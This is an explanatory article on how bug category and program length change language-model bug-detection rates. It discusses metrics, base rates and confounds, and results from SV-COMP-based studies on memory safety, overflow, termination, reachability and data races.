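# How Bug Category and Program Length Change Language-Model Bug-Detection Rates

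## What a bug-detection rate measures

A bug is a mistake in a program's source code. It may stop the program from running, make it give wrong answers, or let an outsider do things the programmer never meant to allow. Programmers look for bugs by reading code, running tests, and using static analysers, which check source code without running it. They now also use large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and code and can answer questions about a program in ordinary words. A programmer may use a model to check a colleague's change before it goes into a project, or to search old code for security flaws.

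The usual measure of success is the detection rate, which is the share of the bugs present that the model reports. Many papers call this "recall". If a test contains 200 bugs and the model reports 150 of them, its detection rate is 75%. The rate depends not only on the model but also on which bugs the researchers chose, how much code surrounded them, exactly what the researchers asked, and how readily the model labels correct code as buggy.

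### Kinds of bug

A syntax error breaks the grammar of the programming language. Here the colon after `10` is missing, and Python rejects the file before running any of it:

```python
if total > 10
    print(total)
```

An off-by-one error is a loop bound, index or comparison that is wrong by one step. Python's `range` stops just before its upper limit, so this loop, which should add up the numbers from 1 to n, leaves out n:

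```python
for i in range(1, n): total += i
```

Code with a wrong variable or operator can run without raising an error. *Language Models are Better Bug Detector Through Code-Pair Classification* (Alrashedy and Binjahlan, 2023) includes a real example, a function that returns `abs((new - old) / old)` where the corrected version divides by `new`. The faulty line looks normal, so a reader has to know what the function is for to spot the bug.

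Concurrency bugs arise when several threads, which are strands of one program running at the same time, share data. The commonest example is the data race: two threads access the same memory without synchronisation and at least one of them writes. Suppose two threads both run this line:

```c
hits = hits + 1;
```

If two threads incrementing a counter both read 5 before either writes, both write 6, and the program loses a count. This does not happen on most runs, so testing is poor at catching races.

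Numerical bugs come from the limited precision of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store fractions. The line below suffers from cancellation, the loss of accuracy when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers:

```python
y = 1 - math.cos(x)
```

The formula 1 − cos(x) is mathematically correct, but in standard double precision the line returns 0 for x = 0.000000001 because the cosine rounds to exactly 1. The true answer is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹.

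A memory-safety violation is an invalid access or release of memory, or a leak. It is mainly a problem of C and C++, where programmers manage memory by hand. In this example the program gives a block of memory back and then writes to it, a "use-after-free":

```c
free(buf);
buf[0] = 'x';
```

*The Illusion of Safety* (2026) lists other memory errors that an automatic checker looks for: accessing memory past the end of an array, using a null pointer, and releasing the same block twice. Each type of error has a number in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses in which use-after-free is CWE-416.

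Security bugs, or vulnerabilities, are those an attacker can exploit. A classic one builds a database query out of whatever the user typed:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

Someone who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name gets every row in the table.

These categories overlap, which makes studies harder to compare. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a C function that stores a text length in an `unsigned short`, a type that cannot hold a value above 65,535. A longer input makes the length overflow, so the program reserves too little memory and a later line writes past the end of it. The root cause is an arithmetic error, the symptom is a memory-safety violation, and the result is a security flaw. One study might count it under "overflow" and another under "out-of-bounds write".

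### Detections, false alarms and rare bugs

The simplest test is the verdict task, in which the model only says whether a program has a bug of a stated kind. Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, use this design on C programs of up to 400 lines with proven verdicts. Every answer falls into one of four groups: a buggy program that the model reports (a true positive, TP) or misses (a false negative, FN), and a correct program that it reports (a false positive, FP) or passes (a true negative, TN). The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

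- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of buggy programs that the model reports.
- False-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of correct programs that it calls buggy.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its reports that are real bugs.
- F1 score = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

A detection rate alone is a poor measure of whether a model can tell buggy code from correct code, because a model that calls everything buggy scores 100%. In *Calibration Without Comprehension*, Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026) gave models pairs of Linux kernel samples, one vulnerable and one repaired. On the older part of their set, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 96.1% of the vulnerable samples but passed only 4.5% of the repaired ones, while GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.7% and passed 93.6%. Their detection rates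 differ by 90 points, but each model's two figures average about 50%, the score expected from random guessing.

Precision has a different weakness: it depends on how common bugs are. Take 1,000 functions of which 10 are buggy, and a model with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. It reports 9 of the 10 bugs. It also reports 5% of the 990 correct functions, which is about 50. A developer who works through the list finds one real bug in every six or seven reports. Now give the same model 1,000 functions of which half are buggy:

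| | 10 buggy in 1,000 | 500 buggy in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 9 | 450 |
| False reports | about 50 | 25 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 15% | 95% |
| F1 score | 26% | 92% |

The model has not changed. Overlooking this dependence is the base-rate fallacy, and *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that precision and recall can mislead when a test set contains too many of the rare cases. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is even more misleading. In the left-hand column the model is 95% accurate, but a model that never reports a bug would be 99% accurate.

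Published test sets vary widely in their share of faulty code. Vulnerable functions make up 45.5% of Devign and 5.1% of MegaVul, two common collections that Zibaeirad and Vieira describe. About 20% of the tasks in the collection Bayer and colleagues drew from are faulty, and they rebalanced it to 50%. In realistic datasets, where vulnerable code is rare, a detector can have high accuracy and still miss most vulnerabilities. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) reports 95% accuracy for ReVeal, an older neural detector, but 2% precision and a 10% detection rate. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, tested two detectors on nine datasets and concluded that the scarcity of vulnerable code is a central reason results vary so much between datasets.

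F1 has the same problem because it is calculated partly from precision. On a half-buggy set, answering "buggy" every time gives an F1 score of 67%. In Alrashedy and Binjahlan's test, GPT-3.5 had an F1 score of 61% and an accuracy of 54% on a roughly half-buggy set. So the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, reported together, compare best across test sets, since neither changes merely because a set has more or fewer correct programs.

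### What the researchers ask for

Two other tasks require more than a verdict. In localisation, the model has to name the line, function or file that contains the bug. In free-form review, it reads code or a proposed change and writes whatever comments seem useful, without being told that there is a bug or what kind it is. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats flagging a defective change, locating the issue and writing the comment as separate tasks. Most security research uses the verdict task. According to a survey cited in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025), 88% of studies of machine-learning vulnerability detection have the model give a verdict on a single function.

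A model's detection rate falls when it must also locate and explain a bug. Le and Huynh (2026), in *X-LocVul*, express this as a product of three probabilities: the chance of a correct verdict, the chance of the right location given a correct verdict, and the chance of a correct explanation given both. As an invented example, a model might flag 90% of buggy functions, find the right line in 70% of those, and correctly explain 80% of the bugs it locates. Its detection rate would be 90% if researchers checked only the verdict, 63% if they also checked the location, and about 50% if they checked the explanation too.

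How much a correct verdict overstates a model's understanding of a bug depends on the model. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test on code that describes computer hardware, audited the reasons behind 1,309 correct detections and found that 94% cited the real defect. For the strongest models, the verdict was a fair proxy for finding the defect. But Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy and correctly explained only 41%. Models can also give wrong reasons for correct verdicts on short programs. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gives five-line examples that top models correctly call invalid while citing the wrong rule. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) used a stricter audit that looked for contradictions within the model's argument, and often found them behind correct verdicts.

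Many bugs occupy several lines, so a localisation score depends on whether a model must name all of the faulty lines or only some. *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025) found that models were much better at naming some of the lines than all of them.

In free-form review, the usual measure is the hit rate, the share of labelled defects that at least one model comment identifies. Benchmarks of pull-request review by defect category use this measure (a pull request is a set of proposed changes to a project that others review before it is merged). False alarms are hard to count because a comment that matches no labelled defect may be a false alarm or may point to a real bug that the human reviewers overlooked.

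Even within the verdict task, small changes in the prompt's wording change the rates substantially. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested GPT-4o on correct and buggy solutions to HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. When they asked only for yes or no, the model rejected 97.6% of the buggy solutions and 26.2% of the correct ones. When they also asked for an explanation and a fix, it rejected all the buggy solutions and 73.2% of the correct ones. The detection rate alone makes the longer prompt look slightly better, because it leaves out the 47-point rise in false alarms. (Their tables treat "correct" as the positive answer, so their "false-negative rate" is the false-alarm rate as defined above.)

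Telling a model what to look for can lower its detection rate. When Zibaeirad and Vieira added a hint naming the weakness to check, Mistral's detection rate fell from 88.2% to 20.1%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 89.5% to 26.1%. The hint seems mostly to have made the model less likely to answer yes. Giving a model the fixed code for comparison is more useful. GPT-3.5 was 54% accurate when Alrashedy and Binjahlan showed it one function, and 73% accurate when they showed it the buggy and fixed versions together and asked which was which. But few people looking for an unknown bug have the fixed version. *Active-SWE* (2026) is closer to working conditions and finds that coding agents, which are models that can search and run a project's code, fix fewer bugs when they have no issue report to guide them.

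### Measures of length

Researchers measure length in lines, tokens or files, or by the size of a change. Lines are easy to count, but one line may hold a single bracket and another a dense formula. Tokens are the units of text a model reads, usually short pieces of words or code, so token counts better reflect how much the model has to process. There is no fixed conversion between lines and tokens. Bayer and colleagues sort programs from the 2025 Software Verification Competition by number of lines. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) uses programs from the same competition but measures them in tokens. The median program has 6,000 tokens, and nine in ten have 20,000 or fewer.

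When program length is measured in files or functions, it also affects whether the model can see the evidence for a bug. Zibaeirad and Vieira describe a kernel bug in which one file defines a yes/no flag where the kernel needs a running count of references. Code in a second file sets that flag and looks valid, so only someone who reads both files can tell that the result is a use-after-free. Missing code also causes false alarms. In an example from Li and colleagues, the repaired function still looks dangerous unless the reader knows that its memory-allocation helper shuts the program down on failure. More code can therefore surround a bug with irrelevant lines, which would probably lower detection, or include the lines that reveal it, which would probably raise detection.

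The natural unit for review is the change. Khan and colleagues distinguish chunks (a few adjacent edited lines), files, commits and pull requests. A ten-line change to a million-line project is short if we measure the change and very long if we measure the project. The number of lines the bug itself occupies is a separate quantity.

Many studies barely vary program length. About 83% of the studies surveyed in *LLMs in Software Security* (2025) analyse isolated snippets, and models often score better on snippets than on real projects.

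### When the mix of bugs changes with length

Suppose a model detects 90% of syntax errors and 40% of data races, and that these rates are the same in programs of every length. Suppose also that the bugs in the short programs of a test set are mostly syntax errors, and the bugs in the long ones mostly races:

| | Syntax errors | Data races | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | 80% of bugs | 20% of bugs | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80% |
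| Long programs | 20% of bugs | 80% of bugs | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% |

The overall rate drops by 30 points, and a chart of detection against length would show a steep decline, even though length has no effect. This composition problem can also hide a real effect of length if the longer programs contain easier bugs. It distorts comparisons between categories too. If races appear mainly in long programs, a low score for races may be due to the length of the programs rather than the type of bug.

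The cleanest way to isolate the effect of program length is to keep one bug and add code around it, so that the bug's category stays constant. Planting the same kind of bug in many correct programs of different sizes also keeps the category constant, but those programs may differ in more than size.

Without an experiment, researchers can compare each category with itself across lengths, or average the categories with the same weights at every length. With equal weights, both rows in the table above average 65%, and the false decline disappears. Bayer and colleagues' test allows the comparison within a category because it has 100 tasks of varying lengths for each of five properties. Only 50 of each 100 contain a violation, so splitting them by length leaves few in each group. The comparison also does not rule out that races in long programs are subtler than races in short ones.

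In collections of bugs from real projects, a difference in detection rate between short and long programs may partly reflect different kinds of bugs, unless the researchers break the results down by category and length together. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) asked models to judge warnings from a static analyser in industrial code. In the cases where every method failed, the functions were on average 95.6 lines longer than in the dataset as a whole. But the models also did better on division by zero than on null pointers, where the conditions are often intricate, so a larger share of null-pointer warnings in long functions could produce some of that gap. The two variables are even harder to separate in *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection in Python* (2026), because one of its nine categories consists of bugs that involve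 several interacting components. Alrashedy and Binjahlan report up to 80% accuracy on functions under 250 tokens and difficulty with those above 2,000, but they don't report how many bugs of each kind either group contained.

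## C programs of up to 400 lines with proven verdicts

Bayer and colleagues measured how detection rates for each bug category change with program length. They gave 14 language models 500 tasks built on 488 C programs. The programs range from 8 to 398 lines, with a median of 56.

### The tasks

The tasks come from the Software Verification Competition (SV-COMP), a yearly contest between tools that try to prove whether a program has a stated property. *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer and Strejček, 2025) describes each task as a program, a property and an expected result. The 2025 competition had 33,353 C tasks and evaluated 62 verification tools. Teams can challenge an expected result they think is wrong, and the organisers drop tasks found to be invalid. An expected result could still be wrong, but many tools have been run on the tasks and could have exposed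 the error.

Bayer and colleagues kept only tasks that fit in one file, and removed the comments because these can give the answer away. They then chose 100 tasks for each of five properties, and in half of each 100 the program violates the property. Two of the properties are memory safety and the absence of data races. The other three are:

- **Overflow:** no calculation with signed integers gives a result too large or too small for its type.
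- **Termination:** every possible execution reaches the end of the program.
- **Reachability:** no possible execution calls a function named `reach_error`.

Termination and reachability are less familiar as bug classes. A termination bug is a loop or recursion that can go on forever, and a single bad input is enough to violate the property. Here `x` is an unsigned integer, which cannot be negative, and it may start with any value:

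```c
while (x != 0) { x = x - 2; }
```

If `x` starts at 3, it goes to 1 and then wraps around to 4,294,967,295. That number is also odd, so `x` never equals 0 and the loop never ends.

Reachability covers any mistake that leads to a state the programmer has marked as impossible. An off-by-one error, a wrong operator or a misunderstood function call could each be the cause, so it is a mixed category. This example is simplified from one in the study, where the main program calls `f(4)`:

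```c
void f(int n) {
    if (n < 3) return;
    n--;
    f(n);
    reach_error();
}
```

`f(4)` calls `f(3)`, which calls `f(2)`, which returns at once. Execution then continues in `f(3)` at the line after the recursive call, and that line is the error.

The definitions are stricter than a working programmer might expect. One program in the set writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte structure, which violates memory safety even though the program would probably run without crashing. The rules are lenient in other ways, since reading uninitialised memory does not count as a violation and the prompt includes the assumption that memory allocation always succeeds.

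In this verdict task, the prompt gives the property's name and definition, with instructions to go through the code step by step and finish with "OKAY" or "ERROR". Each model did every task four times. The researchers left off extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before starting its answer, except in DeepSeek R1, which has it built in. They counted missing and unfinished answers as wrong.

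### Detection by property and length

The table gives detection rates for five of the models, first for programs of all lengths and then for those of 101–400 lines. The "B" in a model's name stands for billions of parameters, a measure of its size. The last row is a simple average of the 14 models' published rates.

| Model | All properties | Memory safety | Overflow | Termination | Reachability | Data races |
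|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% → 82.8% | 85.5% → 72.5% | 100% → 100% | 89.0% → 70.0% | 89.0% → 80.0% | 96.5% → 93.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.8% → 84.9% | 88.5% → 85.0% | 92.0% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% | 84.0% → 70.0% | 89.5% → 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% → 67.7% | 86.5% → 75.0% | 85.5% → 52.5% | 85.0% → 75.0% | 67.5% → 42.5% | 96.5% → 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.9% → 34.4% | 39.0% → 5.0% | 52.5% → 10.0% | 88.5% → 92.5% | 55.0% → 45.0% | 49.5% → 15.6% |
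| Mistral Large 3 | 50.2% → 12.5% | 47.0% → 17.5% | 50.0% → 10.0% | 47.5% → 5.0% | 52.0% → 17.5% | 54.5% → 12.5% |
| Average of 14 models | 69% → 50% | 62% → 46% | 67% → 37% | 79% → 67% | 65% → 48% | 71% → 54% |

Every model found a smaller share of the bugs in the longer programs, but the drop varied widely, with GPT-OSS 120B losing 6 percentage points and Mistral Large 3 losing 38. Model size does not explain the difference, since Mistral Large 3 is the larger of the two, with 675 billion parameters.

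Greater length also reduced detection more in some categories than in others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 33 points on overflow but stayed near the top on data races. Qwen3-32B almost stopped finding memory errors and overflows in the longer programs but found non-terminating loops about as often as in the shorter ones. Mistral Large 3 got much worse in every category.

Averaged across all lengths, memory safety has the lowest detection rate, and Bayer and colleagues describe it as the hardest property. But it was the weakest category for only some of the strong models. Sonnet 4.5, for example, was much worse at reachability than at memory safety. In the longer programs, overflow has the lowest average, and it also fell the furthest, by 30 points, although Opus 4.7 found every overflow at every length.

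Five of the six models with the highest overall detection still found at least 90% of the races in longer programs, while several weaker models found almost none. Later tests of concurrency bugs examine this difference in more detail.

The table understates the effect of length because its all-lengths figure includes the longer programs. With the two groups separated, Opus 4.7 found about 94% of the bugs in programs of up to 100 lines and 83% in the rest, while Mistral Large 3 found about 59% and 12.5%. The mix of properties is nearly the same in both groups, so a shift from easy categories to hard ones cannot explain the lower rate.

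### Why overall accuracy hides the drop

Most models kept their accuracy on correct programs as length increased. The figures below for programs of up to 100 lines are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Buggy programs reported, up to 100 lines | Buggy programs reported, 101–400 lines | Correct programs passed, up to 100 lines | Correct programs passed, 101–400 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
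| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 94% | 82.8% | about 98% | 98.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | about 92% | 84.9% | about 93% | 88.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 88% | 67.7% | about 96% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | about 62% | 34.4% | about 95% | 97.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | about 59% | 12.5% | about 98% | 98.5% |

Mistral Large 3 answered "OKAY" to nearly every longer program, so it was right about nearly all the correct ones but detected only 12.5% of the bugs. On a set in which half the programs are buggy, those two rates would give an accuracy of about 56%. With SV-COMP's original mix, in which about 80% of the programs are correct, accuracy would rise to 81% even though the detection rate stayed the same.

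In one run of all 14 models, about 7,000 answers in total, Bayer and colleagues counted 1,069 missed bugs, 148 false alarms and only 57 answers they could not interpret, so unfinished answers do not explain the baseline drop. When the models missed a bug, they gave a clear verdict that the code was fine, most often because they overlooked the case that triggers the bug.

A high detection rate means less when the model also misjudges many correct programs. GPT-OSS 120B found all the non-terminating programs of 101–400 lines, but it correctly labeled only 58% of the terminating ones, so its perfect score partly reflects a tendency to label long programs as non-terminating. Qwen3-32B's 92.5% detection rate is more convincing because the model also correctly labeled 94% of the terminating programs. GPT-OSS 20B is an exception to the general pattern, since its accuracy on correct programs was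 73.5% on the longer ones, compared with 84.8% across all lengths.

### How much ten programs can show

The individual cells in the first table are based on very few programs. In the memory-safety column for 101–400 lines, every model's rate is a multiple of 2.5%, or 1 in 40. With four runs per model, that implies ten buggy programs. The rates for races are multiples of 1 in 32, which implies eight. There are 48 buggy programs across all five properties.

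Bayer and colleagues print a plus-or-minus figure beside each rate, which measures how much the rate varied when a model repeated the same tasks, not how much it would vary with different programs. Opus 4.7's 80% on longer reachability programs has no printed variation because the model found eight of the ten in every run, but with ten other programs it might have found six or all ten.

A standard way to estimate this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which gives a range of true rates reasonably compatible with an observed one. For an observed rate p on n programs, the 95% range is:

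(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If a model finds seven of ten bugs, p = 0.7 and n = 10, and the range is roughly 40% to 89%. Opus 4.7's rate of 72.5% on longer memory-safety programs is close to this case. It found about 89% of the memory errors in the shorter programs. At that rate, it would have found the errors in about nine of the ten longer programs, so the apparent decline amounts to fewer than two programs.

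Some of the other declines are too large to dismiss in this way. Sonnet 4.5 found about 94% of the overflows in programs of up to 100 lines (range 82% to 98%) but only about five of the ten in longer programs (range 24% to 76%). With all five properties combined, Mistral Large 3's range is 52% to 66% on shorter programs and 6% to 25% on longer ones. Opus 4.7's combined ranges are 90% to 97% and 70% to 91%, so a drop is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

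Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that the programs are independent, and competition tasks often come in families of similar programs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a separate formula for clustered test questions and another for choosing a sample size in advance. Averaging over 14 models does not remove the uncertainty, since all of them were tested on the same ten longer overflow programs. If those ten are unusually subtle, every model's detection rate will be lower.

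The longer programs may also come mostly from different groups of tasks than the shorter ones, since SV-COMP's memory-safety tasks include array exercises, linked-list programs and device drivers. The tasks are public, and the researchers did not test whether the models had seen them in training. If short textbook examples are more widely copied, the models may have seen them more often, which could explain some of the gap.

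The evidence supports a lower detection rate in longer programs than in short ones, but not a steady decline with length. Qwen3-32B found 90.0% of the bugs in programs of up to 25 lines and 32.1% in programs of 101–200 lines, where Opus 4.7 found 77.7%. These percentages imply 28 buggy programs of 101–200 lines, which leaves 20 of 201–400 lines. Opus 4.7 must have found about 90% of those 20 and Qwen3-32B about 38%, so the drop does not clearly continue beyond 200 lines.

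Bayer and colleagues suggest that their results are a lower bound on real-world difficulty because real programs are much longer. That seems plausible if only length is considered. But these tasks are meant to challenge verification tools, so a typical 100-line program in the set may be harder than 100 lines of ordinary code.

### Extended reasoning and training on traces

The rates above were measured with extended reasoning off, and they depend heavily on that setting. When Bayer and colleagues turned it on for Qwen3-32B, the model's detection rate rose from 56.9% to 77.8%, while its accuracy on correct programs hardly changed. Detection of memory-safety bugs improved the most, from 39% to 69%.

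The researchers also tried to improve detection through training. They used symbolic execution, which runs a program with unknowns in place of actual inputs. Where an ordinary run might set `x` to 5, a symbolic-execution tool leaves `x` unknown, follows both sides of each branch that depends on it, and records the condition for taking each side. If a path ends in an invalid memory access, the record, called a trace, shows the steps that led there and the inputs that would cause it.

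They ran one such tool, Soteria, on about a million C files from GitHub and obtained some 34,000 usable traces. From these they kept 3,208 in which Soteria had proved that an error occurs on every feasible input. They then continued the training of Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, on those traces for about ten minutes on eight GPUs. Its detection rate changed as follows:

| Qwen3-8B | Extended reasoning off | Extended reasoning on |
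|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4% | 48.0% |
| After training on bug traces | 56.7% | 67.3% |

With reasoning off, the gain seems to come mostly from the model reporting bugs more often, whether or not the program has one. Detection rose by 7 points, but the share of correct programs that the model judged correct fell from 90.7% to 80.0%.

The gain with reasoning on is harder to explain that way. The trained model did pass fewer correct programs, 78.0%, but many of its failures were answers that ran out of space before reaching a verdict. Among finished answers, it passed 90.8% of the correct programs and found 77.1% of the bugs. The untrained model without extended reasoning passed 91.2% and found 50.8%. The 77.1% is probably somewhat too high, since the model may have failed to finish on the harder programs.

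With reasoning off, training on the same 3,208 C files without their traces lowered detection to 40.2%, and training on all the traces, including those with no bug, lowered it to 39.9%. The traces that improved detection came from checks for memory errors, overflows and other undefined behaviour, but with reasoning on, the model also improved at termination, reachability and races. Memory safety remained its weakest category, at 47%.

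Training raised detection at every length but did not remove the effect of length. The trained model with reasoning on found 91.7% of the bugs in programs of up to 25 lines and 57.1% in programs of 101–200 lines. The untrained model fell from 80.8% to 30.4% over the same range. Some of the trained model's drop may come from unfinished answers, because its reasoning often used up the 8,192 tokens allowed for a reply. Tripling that limit raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 points, and 10–14% of the tasks still timed out.

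*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) reduces how much code a model has to consider at once by having it check C programs for memory errors one function at a time. The model starts with functions that call no others and summarizes each one briefly, noting facts such as which memory it reserves or releases and what its caller must guarantee. It then uses those summaries, in place of the full code, to check the functions that call them. Compared with a prompt containing the whole program, this improved results on several groups of SV-COMP tasks, especially for smaller models, but it did not always help and sometimes introduced new errors. The gains suggest that part of the difficulty is keeping track of facts across functions, which line count measures only roughly.

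### Termination in longer programs

*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* tests termination on much longer programs. It uses 2,328 tasks from the same competition, and 34.4% of them are non-terminating. The longest program has 96,827 tokens, but the typical program is probably much shorter than 6,000. The main text gives 6,000 tokens as the median program length, while the appendix gives 6,080 as the mean and about 2,400 as the median length of the prompt, including instructions. All the models except GPT-4o used extended reasoning.

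The models had to say whether a program always terminates, or answer "unknown". If they said that a program does not always terminate, they had to supply a witness, a graph of the endless loop that a separate tool could check. The researchers divided the tasks into three equal groups by length, and every model's mean score fell from each group to the next longer one.

That score is not a detection rate, however. It follows the competition's rules:

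| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Correctly says that the program terminates | +2 |
| Correctly says that it does not, with a valid witness | +1 |
| Correctly says that it does not, with an invalid witness | 0 |
| Says "unknown" | 0 |
| False alarm | −16 |
| Missed bug | −32 |

A model's score can therefore fall on longer programs because its witnesses get worse, even if it finds just as many bugs. GPT-5 found about 98% of the non-terminating programs, judging from its published witness rates, but supplied a valid witness for only 41% of those it found.

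The study also reports the mean program length for each kind of answer. GPT-5's missed bugs were in programs averaging 13,492 tokens, against 4,422 for the programs it correctly called terminating. This looks like a strong effect of length, but it compares non-terminating programs with terminating ones. It is more informative to compare the non-terminating programs that a model missed with those it found:

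| Model | Missed | Found, valid witness | Found, invalid witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13,492 tokens | 4,874 tokens | 10,356 tokens |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6,802 tokens | 4,602 tokens | 10,561 tokens |
| GPT-4o | 3,887 tokens | 3,924 tokens | 13,160 tokens |

For both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, the programs whose bugs they found average about 8,100 tokens when the two groups are combined. The programs GPT-5 missed were longer on average, while those Sonnet 4.5 missed were shorter. However, GPT-5 missed the equivalent of only about 14 programs, so a few very long ones could account for its average. GPT-4o's misses were short partly because it often answered "unknown" on long programs instead of giving a verdict.

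So these results do not establish that models miss more termination bugs as programs grow. They fit reasonably well with Bayer and colleagues' averages, in which termination had the highest detection rate and the smallest drop with length. Bayer and colleagues treat length as a stand-in for complexity and do not claim it is the cause. They also found that GPT-5's errors varied widely with the type of program. It made almost none on simple loops, arrays and recursion, but failed on 15% of one group of multi-threaded programs, mostly through false alarms.

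## Tests of data-race and floating-point error detection

The strongest models did well on data races in Bayer and colleagues' programs, but the task was only to detect whether a race was present. Scores are lower in tests that also require locating the race. The difficulty of detecting floating-point errors also depends heavily on what the model has to infer.

### Why these bugs can look like correct code

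A data race depends on the order in which threads run. This loop is simplified from an example in Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Data Race Detection Using Large Language Models*. The first line tells the compiler to divide the loop's steps among several threads:

```c
#pragma omp parallel for
for (i = 0; i < 999; i++)
    a[i] = a[i+1] + 1;
```

Suppose each `a[i]` starts out equal to i. If one thread runs the whole loop, `a[500]` becomes 502, because `a[501]` still holds 501. With several threads, another thread may already have changed `a[501]` to 503, and then `a[500]` becomes 504. The assignment causes no race without the first line.

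To rule out a race by brute force, a reader would have to consider every order in which the threads' steps could run. Two threads that each take 10 steps can interleave in 184,756 ways. Ruling out races is also hard for dedicated tools. *Sound Static Data Race Verification for C*, by Holter, Saan and colleagues, describes proving real programs free of races as a long-standing challenge. It says most practical race detectors have abandoned soundness, the guarantee that a program the tool passes has no races.

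A numerical error depends on the values that arrive. Nguyen, Sundararajah and Gulzar (2026), in *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software*, use the quadratic formula as an example. When a and c are both 1, it gives one of the roots as:

x = (−b + √(b² − 4)) / 2

For b = 3, the line of code computes the root almost exactly in ordinary double precision. For b = 100,000,000, the true root is about −0.00000001, but the same line returns about −0.0000000075, which is 25% off. The error comes from cancellation, because the square root is almost equal to b. Whether the line is a bug depends on which values of b the program will receive, and a reader can't determine that from the line alone.

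### Naming the racing lines

Chen and colleagues tested four models on 198 short C and C++ programs, 100 of which contained a data race. When they asked GPT-4 only whether each program contained a race, it detected 77% of the races with a false-alarm rate of 29%. Its F1 score of 0.75 was close to the 0.76 of Intel Inspector, a tool that monitors a program as it runs. When GPT-4 also had to name the racing variables and their lines, it got only 14 of the 100 right, and its F1 score fell to 0.19.

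Part of that loss may come from the longer prompt, since asking for details can also change the verdict. GPT-3.5's yes-or-no detection rate fell from 66% to 35% when the prompt also asked for variables and lines, and its false-alarm rate fell from 56% to 27%. Jin and Chen's longer prompt had the opposite effect, making GPT-4o reject more programs.

*DRPBench*, a benchmark presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, applies the stricter scoring to newer models. It uses 1,003 programs from the SV-COMP collection, in which human annotators marked 549 races by variable and line. Of the 15 models tested, Gemini 3 with extended reasoning had the best F1 score, 74.9%. Most scored below 60%, and Llama 3 70B scored 8.8%.

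An F1 score sets only a minimum for the detection rate. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so the detection rate must be at least F1 / (2 − F1). For Gemini 3 that minimum is 0.749 / 1.251, or about 60%, and the true rate could be anywhere from there to 100%, depending on how many of the model's reports were wrong. For Llama 3 70B, either the detection rate or the precision must have been below 9%.

Claude Opus 4.7 had a 96.5% detection rate for races in Bayer and colleagues' test, but it was scored only on its verdicts, and the programs were different. The gap between that rate and these F1 scores therefore does not measure how much harder it is to name the lines. Chen and colleagues' older comparison is better evidence of that because it kept the programs and models the same.

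*DRPBench* identifies two common causes of failure. Models did worse when a shared variable appeared in many places, and they often failed to understand synchronisation that did not use the standard functions. For example, a C programmer can build a lock by hand:

```c
while (atomic_exchange(&busy, 1)) { }
hits = hits + 1;
atomic_store(&busy, 0);
```

The first line sets `busy` to 1, repeating until it finds that no other thread had already set it. If every thread follows this pattern, only one at a time can reach the second line, so there is no race on `hits`. A model that recognises only standard locks would probably report a race here. The problem with repeated variables may also get worse as programs grow, since longer programs usually mention their shared variables more often.

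### False alarms on race-free programs

Some models reach a high detection rate by reporting races almost everywhere. Jain and Purandare (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models in Comprehending and Verifying Concurrent Programs*, used 34 SV-COMP programs of 39 to 172 lines, eight of which contain a race:

| Model | Racy programs reported (of 8) | Race-free programs reported (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
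| GPT-4 | 7 | 7 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 8 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 26 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini called every program racy. The wording of the question may have contributed, since it asked whether the model could identify a "potential data race", and almost any program with threads has something that could fit that description. GPT-4 missed one race but was the only one of the four models to report no race in most of the race-free programs. A later version of Jain and Purandare's *Assessing Large Language Models in Verifying Concurrent Programs* tested newer models and found that GPT-5 was the best at detecting concurrency bugs, followed by OpenAI's o1.

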